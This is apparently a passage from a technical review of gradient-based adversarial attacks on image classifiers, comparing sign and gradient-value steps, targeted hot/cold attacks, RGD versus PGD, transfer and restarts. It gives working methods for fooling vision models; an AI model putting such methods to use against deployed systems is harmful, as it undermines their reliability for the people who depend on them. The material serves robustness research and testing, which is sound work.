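| Values, 32/255 | 0.114 | 0.645 | 51.4% |

At a budget of 8/255, the sign step lowers accuracy to 66.1%, compared with 83.8% for the value step, but its perturbation is four times as long in L2 norm. When the L2 lengths are close, the value step lowers accuracy more. A value step of length 0.324 leaves 76.6% accuracy, while a slightly longer sign step leaves 80.6%. At about twice that length, the value step leaves accuracy 15 points lower than the sign step does. Ismalej and colleagues warn that attacks with the same nominal $\epsilon$ can be tests of very unequal difficulty.

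On MNIST, a sign step of 8/255 over 784 pixels should have an L2 length of 0.88, but the measured average is 0.67 because pixel brightness is limited. Most of the background is already black, so changes that would darken it have no effect.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) describes a similar split in the wider literature. It cites an earlier study in which signs clearly outperformed raw gradients in FGSM, and notes that raw gradients work well in L2 attacks.

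### Larger changes that look smaller

Rozsa and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation in each direction that changes the label, rather than fixing the perturbation's size. Suppose that in the four-pixel example the label changes once the loss has risen by 0.65. FGSM produces this rise with a largest pixel change of 0.1 and an L2 length of 0.173, while FGV needs a largest pixel change of 0.128 but an L2 length of 0.144. FGV examples should therefore usually have larger L-infinity distances and smaller L2 distances than FGSM examples.

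This helps explain why FGV examples on MNIST had larger L-infinity distances than FGSM examples but higher PASS similarity scores. Rozsa and colleagues attribute the higher scores to FGV's more concentrated perturbations, which do less structural damage.

However, a concentrated change can alter what the picture shows. Lyu and colleagues took L2-scaled gradient perturbations that were barely visible on MNIST digits and made them ten times larger. A 2 lost a corner and looked something like a 7, a 3 gained strokes that made it resemble an 8, and a 6 began to look like a 5. With perturbations that large, a person might agree with the network's new label, and the image would no longer count as adversarial.

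### Why the loss gradient favours one wrong class

FGSM and FGV together give at most two examples per image, and both tend to lead to the same wrong label. The reason lies in the cross-entropy loss. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, $p_j$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct class. Then

$$g = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y).$$

In the loss gradient, each wrong class contributes a push towards itself and away from the correct class, weighted by its current probability. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for bird, and the correct class is cat. The probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so the push towards dog has about 55 times the weight of the push towards bird. The loss gradient therefore points almost entirely from cat towards dog. This is consistent with the result for the handwritten 9, where FGSM, FGV and an attack aimed at the network's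 second choice all produced a 4.

A simple way round this is a targeted attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes a one-step version that uses the gradient sign:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{target}})\big).$$

The target can be a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Running the step once for each wrong class gives one direction per class.

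### The hot/cold method

Rozsa and colleagues reached a similar goal without using the loss. Their hot/cold method picks a target class $t$, the "hot" class, and treats the correct class $y$ as "cold". It reads the logits for the original image and builds a new vector $\omega$ with one entry per class:

$$\omega_j = \begin{cases} |z_j| & \text{if } j = t,\\ -z_j & \text{if } j = y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

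With the logits above, targeting dog gives $(-5, 3, 0)$ and targeting bird gives $(-5, 0, 1)$. The absolute value makes the bird class's weight positive even though its logit is negative.

The next task is to turn $\omega$ into changes to pixels. Backpropagation normally begins with the derivative of the loss. Here the attacker inserts $\omega$ at the logits and runs the backward pass from there, which gives

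$$\eta = \sum_j \omega_j \nabla_x z_j = |z_t|\,\nabla_x z_t - z_y\,\nabla_x z_y.$$

This is the gradient of the weighted sum $\sum_j \omega_j z_j$ with the weights held fixed, so any software that computes gradients can compute it. Rozsa and colleagues used the Caffe library and had to delete a few lines of code that stopped backpropagation from starting at a chosen layer. Each new target needs one more backward pass. An attacker can also take the sign of $\eta$, which keeps the choice of target but discards the sizes of the entries, as FGSM does. In the MNIST experiments, this significantly lowered PASS.

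Any positive hot value and any negative cold value would give a usable direction. Rozsa and colleagues used the logits because logits reflect the relative scale of the two classes, and found that this generally worked very well. However, adding 5 to every logit changes the dog vector to $(-10, 8, 0)$, which points in a different direction, even though all the probabilities stay the same. If the correct class had a negative logit, $-z_y$ would be positive and the step would strengthen the class it should weaken. That should be rare, since the largest logit is usually positive, but an implementation ought to check for it.

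### Finding the nearest misclassified point

The attacker must also choose how far to move along the direction $\eta$. They try $x + s\eta$ for growing values of $s$, taking larger steps as the search goes on, until the label changes. Binary search then repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one, keeping the half that contains the change of label. Rozsa and colleagues rounded every image to whole pixel values between 0 and 255 so that the results were real image files.

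Suppose that the logits change linearly and that the gradients of the three logits are perpendicular and each have length 1. Moving along the dog direction changes the cat logit to $5-5s$ and the dog logit to $3+3s$. If the search doubles its step, it might try 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, and the label first becomes dog at 0.32. Binary search then tries 0.24, which is still cat, and 0.28, which is dog, and converges to the crossing at $s = 0.25$. Apart from the one backward pass, the search needs only forward passes.

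A search with growing steps works because misclassified points usually form long stretches. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one MNIST image, the logits were almost piecewise linear in $\epsilon$, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range. If the misclassified points had been in small, isolated pockets, the search would have jumped over most of them. It can still miss a short stretch, so "nearest" means the nearest point that the search detects.

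### Aiming at a class does not mean reaching it

The search stops at the first wrong label, which may not be the target. In the three-class example, the bird direction lowers the cat logit to $5-5s$ and raises the bird logit to $-1+s$, but the dog logit stays at 3. The cat logit falls below the dog logit just after $s=0.4$, when the bird logit is only about $-0.6$, so an attack aimed at "bird" returns another example classified as "dog".

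The next table gives the L2 distance at which each direction first changes the label, and the distance at which it reaches "bird", if it ever does.

| Direction | Weights on cat, dog, bird | First wrong label | Reaches "bird" at |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | −0.121, 0.119, 0.002 | dog, at 1.41 | never |
| Hot/cold, aimed at dog | −5, 3, 0 | dog, at 1.46 | never |
| Hot/cold, aimed at bird | −5, 0, 1 | dog, at 2.04 | 20.4 |
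| Target loss, aimed at bird | −0.879, −0.119, 0.998 | dog, at 3.51 | 4.78 |

The last row uses the gradient values of the loss for the label "bird". This loss puts a larger share of the weight on bird and also slightly lowers the dog score, so the step reaches "bird" at less than a quarter of the distance hot/cold needs. The shortest possible distance is 4.32. Hot/cold does badly here because it gives bird a weight of only 1 and ignores the dog score. The distances would differ in real networks, which are not linear, but the problem remains whenever an untargeted class lies closer than the target.

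Goodfellow and colleagues found that the success of one-step targeting can vary widely between classes. They started from random noise, so the results were not adversarial examples, and took one step to raise the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, averaging 75.3% over the ten classes. They warned that success might fall with more classes, because a step may accidentally raise the probability of a different class.

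An attacker who only needs distinct images can stop the search at the first misclassified point. If the labels must also be distinct, the attacker can continue until the model returns the target class and accept a larger perturbation. A report on the method should give both the number of targets tried and the number of labels obtained.

### How much the directions overlap

Every hot/cold direction for an image includes the same cold part, the push away from the correct class. With orthonormal class gradients, the cosine between the dog and bird directions is

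$$\frac{(-5,3,0)\cdot(-5,0,1)}{\sqrt{34}\,\sqrt{26}} = \frac{25}{29.7} \approx 0.84.$$

This is an angle of about 33°. The two directions are linearly independent, but the component of the bird direction perpendicular to the dog direction has only 54% of the bird direction's length. FGV adds even less to the set, because its cosine with the dog direction is 0.97.

Overlap depends heavily on the weights. In the same example, the target-loss directions for dog and bird have a cosine of 0.40, because the hot part has about as much weight as the cold part. With hot/cold, the overlap instead grows when the targets' logits are near zero. If two targets both have a logit of 0.1 and the correct class has a logit of 5, the cosine is 0.9996, and the two attacks are practically the same. A dataset with 1,000 classes offers 999 targets per image, but many of the directions could be almost identical.

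Class gradients in a real network are not orthonormal either. If the dog and bird gradients had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, as related classes might, the overlap between the two hot/cold directions would rise from 0.84 to 0.89. If the gradients were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.5, the overlap would fall to 0.79. The number of targets is therefore a poor measure of variety, which has to be measured on the perturbations themselves.

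Some visual evidence suggests that the method finds different perturbations. Rozsa and colleagues report that many of their perturbations had a strong visible structure, whereas those from earlier methods mostly looked like random noise. They argue that such structures are more likely to occur naturally. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls this observation anecdotal. A structured look also does not show that the perturbations differ from each other.

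### Going further along the same line

The nearest misclassified point lies just across the boundary between two classes. Rozsa and colleagues also wanted images further past the boundary, which they called hard positives. A human viewer would still place these images in the original class, but the network misclassifies them by a wider margin. To make one, the attacker multiplies the perturbation by a constant of at least 1 and checks that PASS stays above the cutoff. The MNIST experiments used factors such as 1.05 and 1.10.

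In the three-class example, moving in the dog direction produces a tie at $s=0.25$, where both logits are 3.75. Scaling this step by 1.05 puts dog ahead by 0.10, and scaling it by 1.10 puts dog ahead by 0.20. Even small extensions lower PASS, so the cutoff limits the scaling factor.

Scaling a perturbation produces more images with little extra computation, but the perturbations differ only in size. Before rounding and clipping, all the scaled versions have a cosine of 1 with one another, and the resulting images nearly always share a label. Changing the target class can change the perturbation's direction. For an MNIST digit, nine targets at three scales each give 27 images but at most nine directions, some of which are similar. Comparing cosines across targets at a single scale measures differences in direction separately from differences in size.

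On MNIST, hot/cold attacks with nine targets produced about 340,000 training images, almost exactly nine times the 37,663 from FGV. This suggests that where FGV produced an example, nearly every hot/cold target did too. On ImageNet, Rozsa and colleagues took 15 images from each class and targeted the 20 highest-scoring wrong classes. About 250,000 results passed the PASS cutoff, or nearly 17 per original image. Rozsa and colleagues did not publish cosines for these sets, and the counts alone don't measure how much the examples vary in direction.

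### Results on eight ImageNet networks

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa and colleagues compared FGSM, FGV and hot/cold on eight networks. The networks' error rates on validation images ranged from 43% for a version of AlexNet to 25% for ResNet-152. They chose ten training images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using only images that every network classified correctly. The hot/cold attack used only the highest-scoring wrong class, so each method produced at most one example per image and network.

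All three methods had high success rates, and hot/cold came close to 100% on every network. FGV and hot/cold perturbations had significantly larger L-infinity norms than FGSM perturbations, but their PASS scores were comparable or higher. The pattern from MNIST therefore also holds for photographs, though less strongly. More accurate networks generally needed larger perturbations.

Some attempts failed because the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel, which leaves FGSM and FGV without a direction. This may happen because every term in the loss gradient includes the probability of a wrong class, and these probabilities are tiny when the model is very confident. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace such gradient errors to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and relate them to the gap between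 the two highest logits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a logit gap above about 17 between two classes makes the correct class's probability round to exactly 1, which removes the part of the gradient that pushes the input away from that class. With a gap of around 100, the wrong class's probability also becomes zero.

The eight-network comparison used training images, on which networks tend to be especially confident, so limited precision probably caused at least some of the zero gradients. Hot/cold avoids this problem because it starts from the logits and never multiplies by a tiny probability. Its near-perfect success rate fits this explanation, which the comparison did not test separately.

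Common libraries average the loss over a batch of images, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size and can make small gradients even smaller. In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, an L2 attack with 32 steps fooled Inception-v3 on 94.5% of images when it processed them one at a time, and on 85.5% in batches of 128. Summing the loss over the batch instead of averaging it removed the effect.

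Other attempts in the eight-network comparison failed because no step along the direction, however large, changed the label within the valid range of pixel values. Longer FGSM steps also brought limited gains in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The error rate on ImageNet stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget grew from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Rozsa and colleagues set no PASS cutoff in the eight-network comparison, so its success rates are not limited to valid examples. They acknowledge that some of the perturbations were highly visible. They also did not measure how similar the three examples of each image were to one another.

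Rozsa and colleagues also measured transfer, meaning how often examples made on one network fooled another. FGSM examples transferred best, mostly between networks of similar design. Of those made on VGG-16, 29.0% also fooled VGG-19. The rates between the two versions of GoogLeNet were 14.2% and 12.9%. No set of FGV or hot/cold examples had a rate above 10% on any other network. Rozsa and colleagues think FGSM transfers better because it also makes large changes to pixels that hardly matter to the original network, and some of those pixels may matter to another.

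Perturbation size may be a simpler explanation, because the attacks stopped at the nearest misclassified point and FGSM usually needs a longer L2 perturbation to get there. Cheng and colleagues removed that advantage in a ten-step attack by giving sign and value steps the same L2 length and the same overall L-infinity budget. Examples made on Inception-v3 then fooled Inception-v4 29.4% of the time with signs and 41.9% of the time with values. The two experiments also differ in that one took a single direction and the other recomputed the gradient at each step, but they rule out a general claim that discarding the gradient's magnitudes improves transfer.

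## Repeating the step with gradient values

Under an L-infinity budget, a single sign step usually raises the loss more than a step that uses gradient values and has the same largest change to any input value. PGD repeats the sign step many times, and removing the sign function usually weakens it too. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute much of this weakening to the clipping after each step. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), uses gradient values but never clips the perturbation it stores between steps. RGD is slightly stronger than PGD in attacks with few steps.

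### Three update rules

Let $u^t$ be the perturbation that an attack stores after $t$ steps, and let $c^t$ be the same perturbation with every entry clipped to between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. All three attacks compute the loss gradient $g^t$ at $x + c^t$ and return the final clipped perturbation.

| Attack | Update |
|---|---|
| PGD | $u^{t+1} = c^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)$ |
| PGD with gradient values | $u^{t+1} = c^t + \alpha\,g^t$ |
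| RGD | $u^{t+1} = u^t + \alpha\,g^t$ |

If a pixel has a budget of 8 and its stored value in RGD has reached 20, its clipped value is 8. An update of −3 lowers the stored value to 17, so the clipped value stays at 8. An attack that stores the clipped value instead goes from 8 to 5. If the updates of −3 continue, the RGD pixel leaves its limit only at the fifth update, when its stored value falls to 5. By then the other attack has reached −7.

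When RGD starts from zero, its stored perturbation is $\alpha$ times the sum of all the gradients so far. Each pixel's final value therefore depends on the gradients from every step, and large gradients affect it more than small ones. PGD with gradient values loses part of this sum whenever it clips.

### Why deleting the sign function weakens PGD

Gradient entries within one image can differ greatly in size, but the same step size has to work for all of them. Suppose one pixel has gradient entries of 1, 1 and −0.3 over three steps, and another has 0.01 at every step. The budget is 8, PGD moves by 2 per step, and the other two attacks use $\alpha = 100$.

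| Attack | First pixel's output | Second pixel's output |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 6 |
| PGD with gradient values | 8, 8, −8 | 1, 2, 3 |
| RGD | 8, 8, 8 | 1, 2, 3 |

In PGD with gradient values, one mild gradient of −0.3 moves the first pixel from one limit to the other and outweighs two stronger gradients. A smaller step size would prevent the jump but leave the second pixel close to zero. RGD avoids both problems because the first pixel still has a stored value of 170.

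Yang and colleagues compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10 against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using a budget of 8/255 and seven steps. The last column gives the share of pixel values that ended at the limit of the budget.

| Attack | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with gradient values | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
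| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Removing the sign function from PGD weakened the attack. Robust accuracy was 1.35 points higher, and many pixels stayed near their starting value of zero. RGD was stronger than PGD, with robust accuracy 0.31 points lower, or about 31 of the 10,000 test images. PGD started from a random point and the other two attacks started from zero, but swapping the starting points changed each attack's robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

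The figures after one step are less informative. When they start from zero, the two gradient-value attacks follow the same rule at the first step, so the three-point gap between them must come from their step sizes, which Yang and colleagues tuned separately.

### Other models and larger budgets

Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step test on models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack. Across 19 combinations of model, dataset and budget, RGD gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD in 17 and tied in two. Its largest lead was 1.15 points, on an ImageNet model with a budget of 4/255. Removing the sign function from PGD without changing what the attack stores weakened the attack in 15 cases and strengthened it in four.

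The benefit of storing the unclipped perturbation is clearest at a perturbation limit of 16/255. On one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 14.19% under PGD, 19.11% under PGD with gradient values and 13.37% under RGD. On a WideResNet-28, the figures were 37.53%, 40.93% and 37.19%. RGD had no advantage over PGD on XCiT, a CIFAR-100 model with a different design, where robust accuracy was 15.28% under both.

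For the ResNet-18, RGD's lead over PGD grew from 0.36 points at a budget of 8/255 to 0.82 points at 16/255. Yang and colleagues suggest that with a small budget, most of RGD's pixels end up at the limit anyway, so the sizes of the stored values matter less.

### How well the explanation holds up

To explain these results, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about how much one step can raise the loss. It covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, and a squared-error loss $L$:

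$$L^{t+1}-L^t \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\,|w_1^\top|\,|w_2|\,|c^{t+1}-c^t|\left(\sqrt{L^{t+1}}+\sqrt{L^t}\right).$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the output and hidden weights, and the bars take the absolute value of each entry. Yang and colleagues conclude that a step raises the loss more when the pixels move further and when the loss is already high. They argue that PGD beats its gradient-value version because using signs moves the pixels further, and that RGD beats PGD because it reaches a high loss sooner.

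The theorem supports much less than that. It gives only an upper limit on the gain, so a small movement cannot raise the loss much, but a large one may not raise it at all. A step against the gradient has the same $|c^{t+1}-c^t|$ as an equal step along it. The role of the earlier loss is also weaker than it looks. Dividing both sides by the final bracket gives

$$\sqrt{L^{t+1}}-\sqrt{L^t} \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\,|w_1^\top|\,|w_2|\,|c^{t+1}-c^t|,$$

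and the earlier loss disappears from the right-hand side. The network's error can grow by at most a fixed multiple of the movement, wherever it starts. A high starting loss helps only because the loss squares the error. An error that grows from 1 to 2 adds 1.5 to the loss, while one that grows from 3 to 4 adds 3.5.

The measurements also suggest that movement isn't the main cause. After three steps, robust accuracy was almost the same under PGD and its gradient-value version. In each of the next four steps, the gradient-value version moved the average pixel further than PGD did, by 0.0048 to 0.0054 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.0032 to 0.0050. Yet over those four steps it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while PGD lowered it by 3.6. Some of the extra movement was probably pixels jumping back and forth, as in the two-pixel example. RGD moved the pixels least over those steps, but accuracy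 was still lowest under RGD at the end.

RGD differs from PGD in both adding gradient values and storing the perturbation unclipped. Yang and colleagues did not test a fourth attack that adds sign steps to an unclipped store, so that every gradient would count equally towards a pixel's final value. RGD's advantage over PGD might therefore come entirely from the unclipped store, with the sizes of the gradients adding little.

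### Longer attacks

Yang and colleagues ran the attacks for 5, 10 and 20 steps at 16/255 and found that RGD's lead over PGD shrank with more steps. They attribute this to the steady movement that PGD gets from using gradient signs. RGD's stored values may also slow it down. If a pixel's stored value has grown to 20 times the budget, the output changes only after a long run of opposing gradients, so early mistakes can persist.

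RGD was also tested as the first two steps of a longer attack. Auto-PGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size and is part of the AutoAttack test suite, ran for 100 steps on 11 models, with and without RGD in place of its first two steps. After those two steps, the RGD version led by 0.6 to 3.0 points. By the end, its lead had shrunk to between zero and 0.33 points, though this gain required no extra computation.

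Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that long runs of PGD with a fixed sign step also often get stuck when they cannot fool the model. PGD returns to a perturbation it has already tried, then repeats the same moves indefinitely. Even so, when they ran up to 1,000 steps on five ImageNet models, PGD came within a point of the robust accuracy from a much more compute-intensive set of attacks in all but one case, which leaves little room for a better update rule. On CIFAR-100 the difference was as much as seven points, so a better rule could matter more there.

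### Choosing the step size

With signs, the step size is the distance each pixel moves. With gradient values, the step size multiplies the gradient, and it usually has to be large because the gradients are tiny. If a gradient entry is 0.00001, moving that pixel by a quarter of an 8/255 budget takes a step size of about 780. Yang and colleagues searched PGD step sizes from 0.2 to 2 times the budget. For the gradient-value attacks, they tried 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on, up to at least 30,000. They kept the setting that gave the lowest robust accuracy. When two attacks differ by a few tenths of a point, the choice of values to try could affect which one looks stronger.

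A multiplier that works in one program may fail in another. If a program averages the loss over a batch of 128 images, RGD needs a multiplier 128 times larger than it would without averaging to produce the same result. PGD is usually unaffected, because averaging doesn't change the signs of the gradients.

The multiplier also controls how much RGD differs from a sign attack. From a zero start, a very large multiplier moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to its limit in one step, which is FGSM. A small multiplier leaves every pixel value short of its limit, which gives FGV. RGD's tuned first step on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell in between, with 34.5% of the pixel values at the limit. RGD results should therefore include this share along with the multiplier.

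Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Power of Decaying Steps* that sign attacks also have a step-size problem. A sign step of size $\alpha$ is the same as a gradient step that multiplies each pixel's gradient $g_i$ by $\alpha/|g_i|$. As the attack nears a maximum of the loss, the gradient shrinks and the multiplier grows, so each pixel still moves by the full $\alpha$ when smaller steps would work better.

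In their test of transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, BIM's success rate fell from 37.1% at two steps to 15.5% at twenty. Xie and colleagues attributed poor transfer from iterative attacks to overfitting, and both causes could contribute. Tao, Dai and colleagues propose a method that prevents any pixel's multiplier from rising between steps. They prove that the method converges when the loss is concave (curves downwards everywhere). A network's loss may not be concave, even within a small budget.

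### What the stored values do for transfer

RGD improves on PGD most in transfer. Yang and colleagues made adversarial examples in ten steps on an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on other models. The success rates on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, were as follows.

| Model | PGD | PGD with gradient values | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 100.0% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
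| DenseNet-121 | 77.6% | 42.8% | 81.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 44.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% |
| WideResNet-50, trained to resist attack | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RGD's success rate on DenseNet-121 was 79.7%, compared with 65.7% for PGD. RGD did slightly worse than PGD on the source model in all of these tests, so its better transfer does not come from fooling the source more often.

Deleting only the sign function reduced transfer to ordinary models but, at 16/255, increased transfer to models trained to resist attack. Cheng and colleagues found that examples made with gradient values transferred better than those made with signs, even with clipping at every step. One difference is that they rescaled the gradient at each step, whereas Yang and colleagues used a fixed multiplier.

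### Rescaling the gradient

Rescaling methods try to keep differences in gradient size without leaving most pixels almost unmoved. Cheng and colleagues offer two versions of their fast gradient non-sign method. The N version gives every step the L2 length of a sign step:

$$\text{step} = \alpha\,\frac{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}{\|g\|_2}\,g.$$

The K version ranks the gradient entries by size and chooses the multiplier so that the $K$-th smallest moves by exactly $\alpha$. Larger entries move further, up to the clipping limit. A higher $K$ shortens the steps and reduces clipping, so the direction stays closer to the gradient. For ordinary models, Cheng and colleagues chose $K = 120{,}000$ out of 268,203 pixel values, so about 55% of the values would move by more than $\alpha$ before clipping.

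With examples made on Inception-v3, the K version fooled Inception-v4 48.7% of the time, about seven points more than the N version and nineteen more than using gradient signs. But Cheng and colleagues picked $K$ by measuring transfer to the other models, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. The best $K$ was also different for models trained to resist attack: 200,000.

The advantage nearly disappears when the attack uses momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one. The success rates are 59.0% for the K version, 56.2% for the N version and 55.1% for signs. Cheng and colleagues explain that the accumulated gradients are so large that the N version clips most of the pixels. Momentum, like RGD's store, also makes a sign attack depend on earlier gradients, so using gradient values may add less.

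Other methods compress the range of sizes among the gradient's entries. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) takes the logarithm of each entry's size, standardises the results across the image and passes them through an S-shaped function. This turns a gradient of $(0.8, 10^{-8})$ into $(1.46, 0.54)$, whereas the sign function would give $(1, 1)$. The ratio between the entries falls from 80 million to 2.7. With only two entries, the standardisation preserves only their order, so $(0.8, 0.7)$ would give the same result. According to the 2022 version of the paper, tiny gradients make the rescaling sensitive to numerical error, so the method averages over several nearby images.

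That averaging makes its success hard to interpret. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attacks under the same setting, with ten steps, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source. It averaged the success rates over 13 models and defences, including the source. BIM scored 27.7%, and a "staircase" version that takes larger steps where gradients are larger scored 31.4%. Sign steps with momentum scored 38.3%, and a momentum method that replaces the sign with tanh, a smoother function, scored 36.3%.

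The sampling-based method reached 53.9%, far ahead of these. But two sign attacks that combine momentum with other forms of averaging scored 52.7% and 54.7%, so most of the sampling-based method's gain probably comes from averaging rather than rescaling.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) found small gains in a related test. Dividing a gradient entry by its own size gives its sign. The paper instead divides it by a typical size of that pixel's gradients over the run so far, as the optimiser AdaGrad does, so a pixel moves further when its gradient is unusually large for that pixel. At 8/255, with examples made on ResNet-34, this raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 20.6% to 21.4%, and on DenseNet-121 from 24.9% to 28.4%. With momentum, a similar change raised the rate on Inception-v3 from 36.8% to 38.4%.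 In both cases the altered images also differed slightly more from the originals by the paper's main measure of image quality.

These comparisons provide little evidence about which attack is strongest with full access to a model, because nearly all of the iterative attacks fooled their source model at least 99% of the time. Ranking them requires testing on models that resist attack. The only evidence about RGD on such models still appears to come from Yang and colleagues.

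### Strength and variety

Robust accuracy depends only on whether an attack finds at least one adversarial example for each image, so finding a second one for the same image does not lower it further. RGD with a zero start is deterministic, so, like BIM, it returns one output per image. Yang and colleagues report no distances, cosines or label counts for several outputs from the same image, and nobody else appears to have measured how varied RGD's outputs are.

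RGD fooled the model on 31 more CIFAR-10 images than PGD, but this is a net figure. For example, RGD might have succeeded on 100 images where PGD failed, and failed on 69 where PGD succeeded. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) counts the images that only one attack fooled the model on, comparing Auto-PGD with ReACG, a conjugate-gradient attack. ReACG was stronger on most of the 30 models tested, but the counts suggested that running both attacks would work better still. A similar count for RGD and PGD would show whether they complement each other, but not whether either finds several different adversarial examples from one image.

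Sign steps restrict the search to certain directions, but a shortage of directions cannot explain why sign attacks return similar examples. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that the sign function allows only eight directions in two dimensions. For $n$ pixel values it allows $3^n - 1$, or about $10^{1465}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. RGD keeps more pixel changes below the budget's limit, so its outputs can differ in the sizes of their changes as well as the signs, though this adds no variety if every run ends at the same point.

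Random starting points are an obvious way to get several outputs, and they barely weaken RGD. Robust accuracy was 42.91% from a random start and 42.88% from zero. However, the starting values must stay within the budget, while the stored values can grow far beyond it. Later gradients could therefore outweigh the differences between starts, and separate runs might converge on similar perturbations. Running RGD and PGD from the same set of starts and comparing the cosines and wrong labels of the successful outputs would test this.

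## Steering repeated searches towards different examples

Running a deterministic attack twice returns the same adversarial example. Random starting points can lead to different examples, but separate runs can still end in nearly the same place. Suppose an attack on an image can end at any of ten adversarial examples. If all ten are equally likely, ten runs find 6.5 of them on average. If 90% of runs end at one example and the rest are split equally among the other nine, ten runs find about two on average.

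An attacker can make repeated runs more likely to find different examples by changing where each run starts, what it maximises or how it moves. Most of these methods still step along gradient signs, so an attacker can find varied examples without using gradient magnitudes.

### Random restarts

A restart draws a new starting perturbation, usually by choosing each pixel's change at random between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, and then runs PGD as before. With $K$ steps per run and $R$ runs, the attack needs $RK$ gradient calculations per image. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of the $R$ runs succeeds with probability

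$$1-(1-p)^R.$$

A 1% chance per run becomes about 63% after 100 runs.

Mądry and colleagues ran searches from up to 100,000 starting points around a single image and found maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. They also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of maxima. It was highest at the ends and dropped by a constant factor in the middle, but was still well above the loss at a random point.

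This drop is evidence that the maxima are different attacks. If two perturbations shared the changes that cause the misclassification and differed only in unimportant pixels, their midpoint would keep those changes in full, and the loss would hardly fall.

The reported distances between examples, similar to those between random points, and the reported angles near 90° are harder to interpret. On a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, two random points are about 1.42 apart in L2 distance, while two perpendicular perturbations that push every pixel to the limit would be 2.46 apart. The reported distances and angles can both be right only if a typical pixel moves about 58% of the way to its limit. Yang and colleagues found that PGD left 87% of pixel values at the limit, so the reported distances, the reported angles or both are probably imprecise.

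Restarts also have limited value in a robustness test because they tend to reach maxima with similar losses. If one run ends just short of a misclassification, the others usually do too. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six defended CIFAR-10 models using 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Increasing the number of runs from one to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Restarts should work better for collecting more adversarial examples from an image on which the model is already easy to fool, though the model may give many of those examples the same label.

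### Different seeds in black-box tests

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for multiple solutions without gradients, using only the probabilities that a classifier returns. Their search picks a random pixel value, increases it slightly and keeps the change if an objective based on the loss does not fall. Once the label changes, a binary search reduces each altered pixel value as far as possible while keeping the label wrong.

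Zarzecki and Arabas repeated the search with many random seeds on images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (the paper gives the number of seeds as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another). For two CIFAR-10 images, they mapped how much each pixel's change varied between runs. Some regions did not need to change in any run, while others changed in only some runs. The final objective values also varied for many images. They conclude that the problem has many local optima.

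The results show that different seeds reach different successful perturbations, but this could happen without separate maxima. For example, the loss of a linear classifier with two pixels has no separate maxima. If the label flips when the changes to the two pixels add up to 1, one seed might stop at (1, 0) and another at (0.5, 0.5), and the binary search could shrink neither. The published algorithm also lets a pixel change by up to 1, the whole brightness range, so the test does not show how many solutions fit within a small budget. Mądry and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of multiple maxima because their runs continued until the loss stopped rising.

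### One run for each wrong class

PGD often maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, replace it with a separate objective for each wrong class $t$:

$$L_t = z_t - z_y.$$

The MultiTargeted attack runs PGD on $L_t$ for each wrong class $t$ in turn. Each run targets the same class throughout, whereas a run on the margin loss targets whichever wrong class scores highest at its current position.

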